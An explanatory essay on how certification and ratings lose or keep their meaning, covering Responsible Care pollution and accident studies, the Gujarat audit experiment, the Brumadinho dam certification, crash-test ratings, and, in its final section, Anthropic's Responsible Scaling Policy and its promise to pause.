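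In the published study, which covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants fell by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to about four years of that decline. The earlier version, with 2,735 plants, found no significant average effect on pollution per employee, with plausible values ranging from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The method also assumes that a company doesn't use what it learns at plants in one state to reduce pollution at its plants in another. It is therefore safer to conclude that the programme didn't reduce pollution than that it increased it by 15.9%.

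The unadjusted figures make the programme look much better. In the earlier version, members' air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year between 1990 and 2000, compared with 2.6% for non-members. But members started out dirtier, and King and Lenox found that dirtier companies generally improve faster. Federal rules also required plants with large emissions of hazardous air pollutants to install better controls, whether or not they belonged to the programme. A member could truthfully advertise the 11.8%, but readers would probably credit Responsible Care with reductions that would have happened anyway.

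### Peer pressure and accidents

Defenders of the programme argue that companies can influence one another without formal punishments. The codes gave members a shared standard, and workshops let them exchange practical advice. At regional meetings every three months, chief executives of leading companies could put pressure on those who had fallen behind, and a poor record would be embarrassing.

These methods should help the worst companies most, and the pollution data support this a little. In the earlier version of their paper, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that the programme had a more favourable effect at plants that had been dirtier. But it significantly reduced pollution in only about 1% of their observations of member plants. King and Lenox also cite a study of 16 plants in which the programme had the most influence on companies that already had their own environmental programme.

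The codes also asked members to help their suppliers and customers improve. If non-members learned from members in this way, comparing the two groups would underestimate the programme's benefits. This might partly explain why non-members improved faster after 1990, although King and Lenox suggest that the programme may instead have shifted outside attention onto non-members.

The best evidence in Responsible Care's favour concerns accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. According to their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, and there were only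 304 of these.

The estimated 69% reduction depends heavily on what would have happened without the programme. Serious accidents occurred at 1.59% of member plants in an average year, compared with 1.12% of other plants. The estimate assumes that member plants would otherwise have had a rate of 4.31%, nearly four times that of non-members. In the slides, the effect meets only the weakest of the usual thresholds for statistical significance. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran matched members with non-members that had similar observable characteristics, they estimated that the programme prevented 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. That would be a reduction of about 30%, which seems more believable.

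Even if the larger estimate is right, an insurer would have been wrong to treat membership as a sign of a safer plant. Member plants had about 40% more serious accidents than other plants, possibly because they were larger and employed more people. The programme could have made its members' plants safer even though membership still indicated above-average danger.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think the programme worked better for accidents than for pollution because preventing accidents is in a company's interest. Accidents raise insurance and legal bills, and closer attention from managers can prevent some of them fairly cheaply. Reducing pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and many of the pollutants that companies had to report were otherwise unregulated. This explanation is plausible, and it suggests that peer pressure works best where companies already have a reason to act.

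The benefit may not have lasted. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, applied a similar model to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the programme may have helped only in its early years, or that other companies later caught up.

### Certification by outsiders

The association first responded to doubts about self-assessment by having members review one another's management systems from 1996, but these reviews didn't audit compliance with the law. Li and colleagues describe how a campaign organisation, the Public Interest Research Group, tested whether members would share information that the programme required them to make public. In 1992 it telephoned 192 plants with nine questions. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. When the group repeated the exercise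 in 1998, two years after the reviews began, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

In 2002 the association decided to require certification by independent auditors. The requirement took effect in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits, which they must repeat every three years. Andrew King has since claimed some credit for the change. He writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox helped Responsible Care "achieve its promise".

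Later studies are less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared changes in emissions before and after 2005 at 821 member and non-member plants, using data from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect of certification. An unfinished 2013 draft of the paper had reported a reduction in emissions, but the published version did not. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect.

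One likely reason is that the auditors checked management systems rather than emissions. A company passed if it had procedures for setting goals and monitoring progress, whether or not its plants were clean. It may also matter who chooses and pays the auditor, which researchers studied in Gujarat. For accidents, Li and colleagues suggested in 2014 that certification had little to add because companies already had enough reason to follow the safety rules.

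By then the law also required much of what members had originally pledged. The 2013 draft, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, cites an estimate that government rules covered 13% of the programme's activities in 1988 and 75% in 2002. The badge could therefore have become less informative even if every member had kept its promises, because non-members now had to do most of the same things.

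## Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The auditors who certified companies for Responsible Care examined management systems, not emissions. Auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had to measure emissions, but the plants chose and paid them, and the regulator learned very little from their reports. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which about half of 473 plants could no longer choose their auditors. The researchers then measured pollution and the accuracy of the audit reports.

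### Audits that plants bought

The High Court of Gujarat created the audit system in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. The state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, was responsible for about 20,000 plants. Those likely to pollute heavily had to hire an audit firm every year. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons to sample wastewater and the gases from the boiler chimney. They sent their report to the plant and the board.

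The system had safeguards on paper. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board could strike off a firm that filed false reports. It could also close a plant that reported a violation, so plants had a strong reason to look for an auditor who wouldn't find any.

Prices suggest that many succeeded. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. Plants reported an average price of 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000. Auditors were therefore probably leaving out some measurements.

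The board considered the reports too unreliable to use and gave them only a cursory review. Manufacturers then asked the High Court to abolish the audits, partly because the board did nothing with them. In 2010 the court refused and ordered the board to make sure the data did not "collect dust in the archives", according to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016). The law still required plants to buy audits that the board ignored.

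### Readings just below the limit

Duflo and colleagues tested the reports' accuracy with back-checks, which are independent repeat measurements. Staff from engineering colleges arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit reading, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. The table compares the two sets of readings for airborne dust at plants under the old system. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre.

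| Dust reading | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Below 75% of the limit | 20% | 22% |

A cluster of readings just below a limit can have honest causes. Plants may clean their emissions only as much as the law requires, or a regulator friendly to industry may set the limit where most plants can just meet it. In either case the back-checks would have clustered there too, but they were widely spread. They also included more very low readings than the audits did. Auditors apparently found it cheaper to write down a figure just inside the limit than to measure a plant's emissions, so their reports concealed some of the cleanest plants as well as the dirtiest.

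Plants also knew when the auditors were coming and may have run their filters harder that day, which would have lowered the audit readings without anyone lying. This could explain part of the gap, but not why nearly three-quarters of the readings fell in such a narrow band, or why audits cost less than the measurements they were supposed to include.

A report that a plant was within the dust limit was therefore almost worthless. Back-checks put 41% of plants within the limit, and auditors put 93% there. Even if auditors never wrongly reported a violation, the chance that a plant with a good report deserved it was at most

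0.41 / 0.93 = 44%

which is hardly more than the 41% for all plants. Across all the pollutants, the back-checks found 56% of readings within the limits, and the auditors reported 29 percentage points more.

### The experiment

The 473 plants were in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly selected 233 for a new audit system, which ran in 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system differed from the old one in four ways.

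| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Paying the auditor | The plant paid 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool paid a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Back-checks | None for quality control | Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, fees depended on accuracy |

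The flat fee covered the average cost of a proper audit and left a small profit. In the second year, the researchers compared each auditor's readings with the back-checks. They divided each difference by the normal spread for that pollutant to combine pollutants measured in different units. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

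Rechecking a fifth of readings can quite reliably catch an auditor who lies habitually. If each plant has a one-in-five chance of a back-check, an auditor who invents the readings for 15 plants has about a 3.5% chance (0.8¹⁵) of escaping every check, while one who invents them for a single plant has an 80% chance. In the first year the researchers announced no penalty for inaccuracy, though auditors may have worried that the board would strike them off or leave them out of the second year.

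### What happened to the reports

Near the end of the second year, the researchers back-checked plants in both groups. Compared with the back-checks, auditors overstated the share of readings within the limits by 29 percentage points under the old system and by about 5 points under the new one, a reduction of roughly 80%. If we again assume that auditors never wrongly reported a violation, a reading reported as within the limits had at most a 66% chance of being so under the old system and at most a 92% chance under the new one.

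Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors still reported 39% of dust readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks at the same plants.

Several audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, nine of them in 2009 and 15 in 2010. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant in the new system than at a plant in the old one. This difference can't be due to more honest firms volunteering for the new system, since the same firms worked in both. It can't be due to the extra income either, since a firm could have spent that on better work at all its plants. The firms seem to have been more or less honest depending on the terms of each job.

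The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. Under the old system, auditors' readings were on average 0.30 standard deviations lower than the back-checks, and the new system removed about 70% of this gap. When the researchers compared only the same audit firms' work under both systems, the estimate fell to 50% and was no longer statistically significant.

### What happened to the pollution

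About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers surveyed plants in both groups. To measure the effect of the audits alone, they left out plants that were also in a separate experiment on inspections. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. One measure of water pollution is the amount of oxygen that bacteria use to break down the waste. On that measure, a reduction of this size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with a legal limit of 30.

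Most of the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. Air pollution fell by 0.05, too little to distinguish from chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the four economists' research network, reports a 28% reduction in "air and water pollutants". Readers could easily take this to mean that the air improved as much as the water.

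The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The average reduction also depends on extremely high readings from a few plants in the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They consider the high readings genuine because those plants had long records of violations.

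The board's habits probably explain why the other plants did so little. When its inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or ordered the plant's electricity cut off in fewer than 10% of its responses. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest auditor. More accurate reports reduced pollution where the board was prepared to act on them.

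Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but they call these figures "far from definitive".

### Four changes at once

Every plant in the new system got all of the changes, because the sample was too small to test each one separately. We therefore can't learn from the experiment what would happen if somebody else chose the auditor but the plant still paid, or if the plant chose the auditor and a central pool paid. This matters for other industries because reformers there often propose only one of these changes, as in the plan to have a board assign credit rating agencies while issuers went on paying.

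The parts probably depended on each other. With a higher fee alone, an auditor could measure nothing and keep the extra money or return some of it to the client. With back-checks alone, a plant could still look for a lenient firm, so a reputation for leniency would bring in work. With random assignment alone, a plant could still bribe its auditor, and the low fee would not cover the cost of the measurements.

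There is some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy had a separate effect. When accuracy began to affect pay at the start of the second year, reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to its trend. Actual pollution was probably falling, so the auditors had probably become more truthful. But the researchers introduced the bonus for all of these auditors at the same time, so another change that season could have contributed.

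Back-checks may help even where the plant still chooses and pays its auditor, though the evidence is tentative. After checkers visited plants in the old system, the auditors of those plants began to report more accurately, perhaps because they realised they could be checked again. Duflo and colleagues also found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy charged more, so not every plant was looking for the most lenient firm.

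The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. About 30% of plants in each group filed no audit in a given year, and the dirtiest may have been among them. For more complicated audits, where an accountant may take a long time to learn a client's books, the researchers suggest assigning accountants for several years at a time.

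### Inspections by the regulator

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes the separate experiment on inspections, which took place in the same years. The researchers doubled the rate of government inspections at plants chosen at random, so the board couldn't decide where the extra visits went. Compliance rose only slightly.

The board had been using its discretion quite well. Half of the plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while the plants the board expected to pollute most might receive ten. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection chosen by the board reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. An earlier version of the study (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2014) found that the average inspection in the experimental group imposed about half the usual cost on plants, because random visits were less likely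 to reach the extreme polluters that the board punished.

Random assignment thus improved audits but did little for inspections. Plants had been choosing auditors who would give them favourable reports, so removing that choice made the reports more accurate. The board, however, chose where to inspect in order to find the worst polluters, and random visits made no use of what it knew. Even so, the board's information about pollution was poor, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

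### Whether the reform lasted

The board approved changes to the audit system in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015, according to 3ie, the non-profit that funded the audit study. Under the scheme, the board assigns auditors at random for a fixed fee, and academic auditors recheck their work. Since March 2015, software has assigned the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice. J-PAL notes that the plants still pay, but they can't choose the auditor or negotiate the price. 3ie's account doesn't mention the bonus for accuracy, and J-PAL's 2015 press release, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, describes the changes as "part of those tested".

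Random allocation lasted for at least five years. In an April 2020 order, the board postponed that year's audits because of the pandemic and said it would allot auditors "through randomization" before June, according to Simpliance's summary, *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020). The readings could still have become less accurate in that time. To find out, someone would have to compare new audits with back-checks, as the researchers did in 2010.

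India has since adopted part of the idea nationally. In August 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the Environment Audit Rules, which require auditors to be assigned at random. But the rules leave the fee to later guidelines, and they also let auditors do audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company responsible for the site. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can hire auditors to check their own compliance, and that experts think the scheme's integrity will depend on the auditors' independence. State pollution boards may find it hard to check the auditors' work, since nearly half of their approved posts were vacant in March 2025.

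### The stability declaration at Brumadinho

A favourable report can also hide the risk of a sudden disaster. On 25 January 2019, a mining-waste dam owned by the mining company Vale collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil, killing 272 people, including two unborn babies. Four months earlier, a Brazilian subsidiary of the German certification company TÜV SÜD had declared the dam stable, according to *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026), a press release from the human rights organisation ECCHR.

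TÜV SÜD was under contract to monitor and certify the dam, so it had a conflict of interest like that of the auditors in Gujarat. What its staff did is less certain. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse* says TÜV SÜD's subsidiary reported problems with the dam's drainage in March 2018, and its recommendations were largely ignored. It also says employees found that the dam fell short of the required stability factor, a measure of its safety margin, and then used new and faulty calculation methods to declare it safe.

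If that account is right, the declaration lost its meaning because the test for "stable" had become easier. A second engineer, chosen by someone other than Vale, could have repeated the calculation by the original method, as the colleges in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements. But the criminal courts have yet to decide whether these allegations are true, whether Vale put pressure on the certifier, and whether the certifier's staff acted from fear of losing business or from an honest belief in the new method. A single disaster also can't show how common false declarations are, whereas the back-checks in Gujarat covered ordinary plants.

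Prosecutors in the state of Minas Gerais charged 16 people and two companies in February 2020. A dispute over which court should hear the case lasted until December 2022 (ECCHR, 2026). Hearings began in a federal court in February 2026 and should continue until May 2027, after which the judge may send the case to a jury. When the hearings began, 15 defendants faced possible trial, 11 from Vale and four from TÜV SÜD (Agência Brasil, 2026). In April 2026 a higher court reinstated the case against Vale's former chief executive, Fabio Schvartsman, which another court had dismissed in 2024 for lack of evidence (Agência Brasil, 2026). The defence argues that nobody could have foreseen the collapse and blames a survey by the company Fugro for triggering it, according to the news aggregator Particle's *Federal Court Opens Hearings in Brumadinho Dam Collapse Case*.

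Munich prosecutors expect to finish their own criminal investigation by the end of 2026 or early 2027. About 1,400 claimants are also suing TÜV SÜD in Germany for around €600 million, according to their law firm, Pogust Goodhead (*Brumadinho case advances in Germany as court hearing scheduled for May*, 2026). After three days of hearings in May 2026, the firm announced that the Munich court would hear technical experts and witnesses on the company's liability.

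## Crash-test ratings for cars

Crash-test ratings tell buyers how well a new car would protect people in a collision, which nobody can judge from a test drive. Unlike the certifier of the Brumadinho dam, which allegedly switched to an easier test, the organisations that crash-test cars have repeatedly made their tests harder, usually after almost every car could pass the old ones.

### Three programmes and who pays for them

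The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a US government agency, set up its New Car Assessment Program in 1978 and runs it with public money. NHTSA rates cars from one to five stars. According to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, NHTSA each year tests new models that it expects to sell well or that have changed in ways that affect safety.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit, rates cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor in each of its tests. Car insurers fund it, and IIHS (2026) puts their contributions at $600 million between 1999 and 2024. Insurers pay claims when their customers get hurt, so they have little to gain from flattering ratings.

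The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) gives cars zero to five stars. A full set of tests costs several hundred thousand euros, according to Euro NCAP. Whoever nominates a model pays, and that can be its manufacturer, an arrangement similar to the one that went wrong with credit ratings. Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025) limits what a manufacturer can get by paying. Euro NCAP requires the cars to be selected at random, and if a model is already on sale, it generally buys them anonymously from dealers, according to *The Car Selection Explained*. The sponsor usually picks the laboratory, but the same brand can't use one laboratory more than three times in a row. Euro NCAP's member organisations can also nominate a model against its manufacturer's wishes.

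A manufacturer that gets a disappointing result can have the car retested only after it finds the cause of the problem, fixes it on the production line, and recalls or otherwise updates the affected cars it has already sold. A better score on the retest may then reflect a real improvement in the cars.

### Nearly every car near the top

Fewer than 30% of the 1979 models NHTSA tested would have earned four or five stars for protecting the driver in a frontal crash. Among 2007 models, 98% did, according to NHTSA's *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program* (2008). NHTSA introduced stars only in 1994, so it later worked out what the 1979 cars would have earned. Instruments inside the crash dummies produce the scores, so lenient judging can't explain this rise, although it partly explained the rise in online star ratings.

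The ratings still clustered at the top, as they do on a scale where everyone exaggerates. When 30% of cars have at least four stars, knowing whether a car is one of them gives a buyer at most 0.88 bits of information about its safety. When 98% do, it gives at most 0.14 bits. Buyers could still compare four-star cars with five-star ones, but the rating had nearly stopped identifying bad cars because so few cars scored badly.

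NHTSA decided in 2008 to revise the ratings. It kept the frontal crash into a full-width barrier at 35 mph but changed the dummies and the injuries that counted toward the rating. For side protection, it added a crash into a pole with a dummy the size of a small woman. It also combined the frontal, side and rollover ratings into an overall score. NHTSA had planned all this for the 2010 model year but gave manufacturers another year to prepare (Lauron, 2009, *NHTSA Updates 5-Star Safety Rating Program for 2011-MY*).

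Only two vehicles earned five stars overall in the first round, according to CarseatBlog's *NHTSA’s New 2011 Vehicle Crash Test Results*. One was a BMW 5 Series, which had four stars for the frontal crash. CBS News' *Car Safety* says that NHTSA planned to rate 55 models from 2011 and still had 22 to test, so about 33 had been tested. Several models with four stars, such as the Ford Taurus, also held the top award from IIHS. These results can't be compared directly with the 98%, which included four-star ratings and covered only one type of crash. But five stars had clearly become rare enough to give buyers useful information.

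### The small-overlap test

IIHS had a similar problem with its moderate-overlap test, in which 40% of a car's front hits a barrier. By 2012 nearly every new car had a good rating, but drivers were still dying in frontal crashes. About a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of good-rated cars were small-overlap crashes, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). In these, only a front corner of the car hits another vehicle, a tree or a pole. The impact often misses the car's strong front rails, so the cabin takes most of the force.

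IIHS therefore began crashing cars into a rigid barrier at 40 mph, with only the driver's-side 25% of the front hitting it. It first tested 11 luxury and near-luxury models. Claims Journal (2012) reports that two were rated good, one acceptable, four marginal and four poor, including the Mercedes-Benz C-Class and the Audi A4.

Manufacturers responded by strengthening the cabin and, in some cases, extending the bumper or lengthening the side airbags. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models by June 2016, and nearly three-quarters of those models then earned a good rating.

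### The passenger's side

IIHS then crash-tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings on the driver's side. Only one did well enough for a good rating on the passenger's side. The last column of the table compares how far the crash pushed the car's structure into the cabin on each side.

| Model | Passenger's side | Intrusion compared with the driver's side |
|---|---|---|
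| Hyundai Tucson | Good | Slightly more |
| Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more |
| Buick Encore | Acceptable | Virtually the same |
| Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Substantially more |
| Subaru Forester | Marginal | Substantially more |
| Nissan Rogue | Marginal | 10 inches more |
| Toyota RAV4 | Poor | 13 inches more |

The RAV4's door came open, so a real passenger could have been thrown out. With the bumper covers off, only the RAV4 and the Rogue looked different on each side. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical, but IIHS thinks their manufacturers probably used thicker or stronger material only on the driver's side.

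Some of the differences had causes other than designing for the test. Cars are slightly asymmetrical because the supports for the steering wheel and pedals can brace the driver's side. The small differences in the Tucson and the CR-V could also be due to chance. The Encore lost marks because a dummy's head slid between two airbags, although its structure held up equally well on both sides.

Another IIHS test makes it more likely that incentives explain the large differences. IIHS ran the older moderate-overlap test on the passenger's side of the CR-V and the RAV4, and both would have earned a good rating. Countries that drive on the left run that test on the American passenger's side, so a manufacturer selling worldwide has to protect both sides. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test, and it had not previously tested the passenger's side, where the RAV4 did poorly.

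Manufacturers hadn't cheated by strengthening the driver's side first. IIHS had encouraged them to do so if it let them improve more models quickly, since every car on the road has a driver and many have no passenger. The ratings were accurate for drivers, but a buyer who assumed that a good rating also covered the passenger would have been wrong about most of these cars. Nor could the buyer have used the rating to choose among them, because all seven had the same one.

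### After IIHS rated both sides

IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017 and required a good or acceptable rating there for its highest 2018 award. Of the first 13 midsize cars it rated, ten were good, one was acceptable and two were marginal, according to IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017). None had a seriously weak structure on that side.

Midsize cars might already have been better than small SUVs, so later results for small SUVs are a fairer comparison. *IIHS Evaluates Seven Small SUVs in New Crash Test* (2018) reports that five of another seven were rated good, one marginal and one poor. These were different models from the seven in 2016, and some improvement might have come without the new rating. The Forester's marginal rating still applied to the 2018 model. But by 2023, virtually every car IIHS tested was rated good on both sides.

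IIHS did not have time to crash every car it wanted to rate, so it also let manufacturers submit video and data from their own passenger-side tests if they expected at least an acceptable rating. It promised "occasional audit tests", similar to the back-checks in Gujarat. Manufacturers had no reason to submit data on models that did badly, so a buyer would have been wise to ask why a model had no passenger-side rating.

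### Ratings and deaths on the road

Crash-test ratings are useful only if cars that protect dummies also protect people. In its 2023 study, *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, IIHS examined police-recorded frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020, adjusting for differences in drivers and in vehicle type and weight. Drivers of cars with a good small-overlap rating were 12% less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated cars. The reduction was 11% for acceptable cars and 5% for marginal ones, though the 5% figure wasn't statistically significant.

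The records don't show which frontal crashes were small-overlap crashes, so the study had to include them all. Suppose that a quarter of deaths occur in small-overlap crashes and that the rating makes no difference in the others. A 12% reduction overall would then mean a reduction of

0.12 / 0.25 = 48%

in the crashes the test imitates. The true figure is probably lower, because a stronger cabin should help in other crashes too.

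Older tests show larger differences. Drivers of cars rated good in the moderate-overlap test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor, according to HLDI, a research body affiliated with IIHS. For side crashes, Work Truck's *Vehicles With Good Side-Impact Safety Ratings Reduce Driver Risk* (2011) reports a 70% lower risk when another vehicle hits the driver's side. The 70% covers only crashes on the side the test imitates, and the small-overlap test compares cars that mostly did well in the moderate-overlap test already, so the larger differences don't mean that newer ratings are less accurate.

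IIHS produced most of this evidence about its own tests, but some outside research is consistent with it. *Relationship between Vehicle Safety Ratings and Drivers’ Injury Severity* describes a study by Lie and Tingvall, which found that Euro NCAP ratings correlated with differences in severe and fatal injuries, but not in minor ones.

For adults in the back seat, the ratings look much less useful. *Factors associated with mortality in rear-seated adult passengers* covered 172 people who were sitting on the side that was hit, in cars with a side rating. In cars rated good, 58% of them died, compared with 55% in cars rated poor. The sample is small and leaves out crashes that everyone survived. But *Side impact motor vehicle crashes*, which also includes non-fatal crashes, found serious or fatal injuries among 1.9% of such passengers in good-rated cars and 1.6% in poor-rated ones. IIHS's original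 side test included a back-seat dummy, but it was the size of a small woman or a 12-year-old.

Women may also get less protection than the ratings suggest. Abrams and Bass (2024), in *Female vs. male relative fatality risk in fatal motor vehicle crashes*, found that young women were about 20% more likely to die than men of the same age in comparable crashes. They suggest this may be because most crash tests use dummies modelled on an average man, but they can't confirm that from their data.

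A rating can predict deaths, but the 12% difference between good and poor cars doesn't help someone choose a new car if every car in the showroom is rated good. By then, most of the test's benefit has come from manufacturers improving their cars. IIHS estimates that improvements in response to five of its tests saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024. It calculated how many more people would have died if the share of good-rated cars hadn't risen. This method attributes the whole rise to the tests, although government rules and better technology may have caused some of it. IIHS also compares the benefit with the $600 million it received, leaving out what manufacturers and buyers spent on stronger cars.

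### Euro NCAP's revisions

Euro NCAP's top mark was originally four stars. Manufacturers claimed no car could ever earn it, but the Volvo S40 did five months after the first results, according to The AA, a British motoring organisation. More and more cars followed. The scale now has five stars, and Euro NCAP says it will keep making five stars harder to earn rather than add a sixth. It updates the requirements every three years.

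The 2026 update is the largest since 2009, according to Euro NCAP (2025). A car now gets a percentage score for each of four stages: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. Safe driving includes whether the car detects a drowsy driver, and post-crash safety includes whether electric door handles still work after a crash. A car must reach a minimum score in every stage, so a high score for electronics can't make up for a weak cabin. Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) phases in two of the minimums to give manufacturers time. The table shows the minimums beside the scores of the first two cars tested under the new system, from Euro NCAP's *A new benchmark for vehicle safety* (2026).

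| Stage | BMW iX3 | Zeekr 7GT | Five stars in 2026 | Five stars in 2027 | Five stars in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe driving | 73% | 79% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Crash avoidance | 83% | 89% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Crash protection | 86% | 93% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Post-crash safety | 95% | 95% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The BMW and the Zeekr both earned five stars, but if their scores stayed the same, the BMW would get only four in 2028. The rules allow up to five spare points to be moved between neighbouring stages. The BMW would have only three to spare in crash avoidance, and moving them would raise its safe-driving score to 76%, still too low for five stars. The Zeekr would need to move only one point to keep its fifth star.

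Harder tests don't stop manufacturers from improving only what is tested. Michiel van Ratingen, who heads Euro NCAP, said that a company paid to deliver five stars will design its cars to earn them, and called this "the downside of Euro NCAP". Smy reports in *Euro NCAP to stop automakers ‘gaming’ crash tests with real-world testing* that, for crash-avoidance systems, Euro NCAP now announces a range of test conditions instead of the exact speed and set-up, and can test anything within that range. Van Ratingen wants to extend this to crash protection. If IIHS had reserved the right to crash either front corner in 2012, manufacturers that strengthened only the driver's side would have risked a lower rating.

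### Old stars and new stars

Tougher requirements make a five-star rating more informative among new cars, but harder to compare with one from another year. The Alfa Romeo Giulietta earned five stars in 2010 and three in 2017, according to The Car Expert. A car that loses stars because the rules changed is no less safe than before, as the trade magazine Automotive Fleet pointed out when NHTSA revised its ratings. Buyers who don't look at the year will overrate old cars or think a model has got worse.

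Euro NCAP prints the test year next to each rating and lets ratings expire after six years because older results "would mislead consumers", according to its *Application of Star Ratings* (2021). In Australia, which also adopted a six-year limit, CarAdvice's *Five-star safety ratings at risk for Mitsubishi Triton, Nissan Navara, Toyota Prado* found cars still on sale with five-star ratings from 2008. Manufacturers can't advertise an expired Euro NCAP rating, but The Car Expert notes that the motoring press rarely updates its articles.

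Expiring ratings don't help people who buy used cars. Auto Express compared the Dacia Jogger, a cheap new seven-seater with one star, with a similarly priced used 2015 Kia Sorento, whose five stars had expired. The ratings couldn't show which was safer. Five stars now require expensive electronics as well, so a low rating may reflect a lack of driver aids rather than a weak cabin. Retesting some old five-star cars under the new rules would help buyers compare old ratings with new ones, as the second test of the Giulietta did for one model, but each full set of tests would cost several hundred thousand euros.

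## AI companies' safety frameworks and the promise to pause

Euro NCAP decides what a car must do to earn five stars, and carmakers have to accept its decision. AI companies have mostly written their own safety requirements, in documents usually called safety frameworks, and they can rewrite them. A framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a company tests its models for and what the company will do if it finds them. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published the first one on 19 September 2023 and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy.

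Anthropic (2023) limited version 1.0 of its policy to catastrophic risks, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by an AI model. Anthropic also said the policy would evolve, which matters for the later argument about whether the company broke its word.

### What an if-then commitment promised

The policy consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if tests showed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. The policy grouped safeguards into levels, with AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) for the models of 2023 and ASL-3 for more dangerous ones. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 but promised to do so before any model reached ASL-3.

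The promise to pause gave the commitment its force. Anthropic explained in 2023 that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards weren't ready. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to proposals from the British government, called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable.

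Any company can write such a policy, but a careless one should find it harder to keep. Suppose a pause would cost a company $500 million, and promising to pause brings in customers and recruits worth $50 million. A careful company that has already invested in safeguards thinks there is a 2% chance it will have to pause, so the promise costs it $10 million on average. A careless company puts the chance at 20%, so the promise costs it $100 million on average. Only the careful company gains by making the promise.

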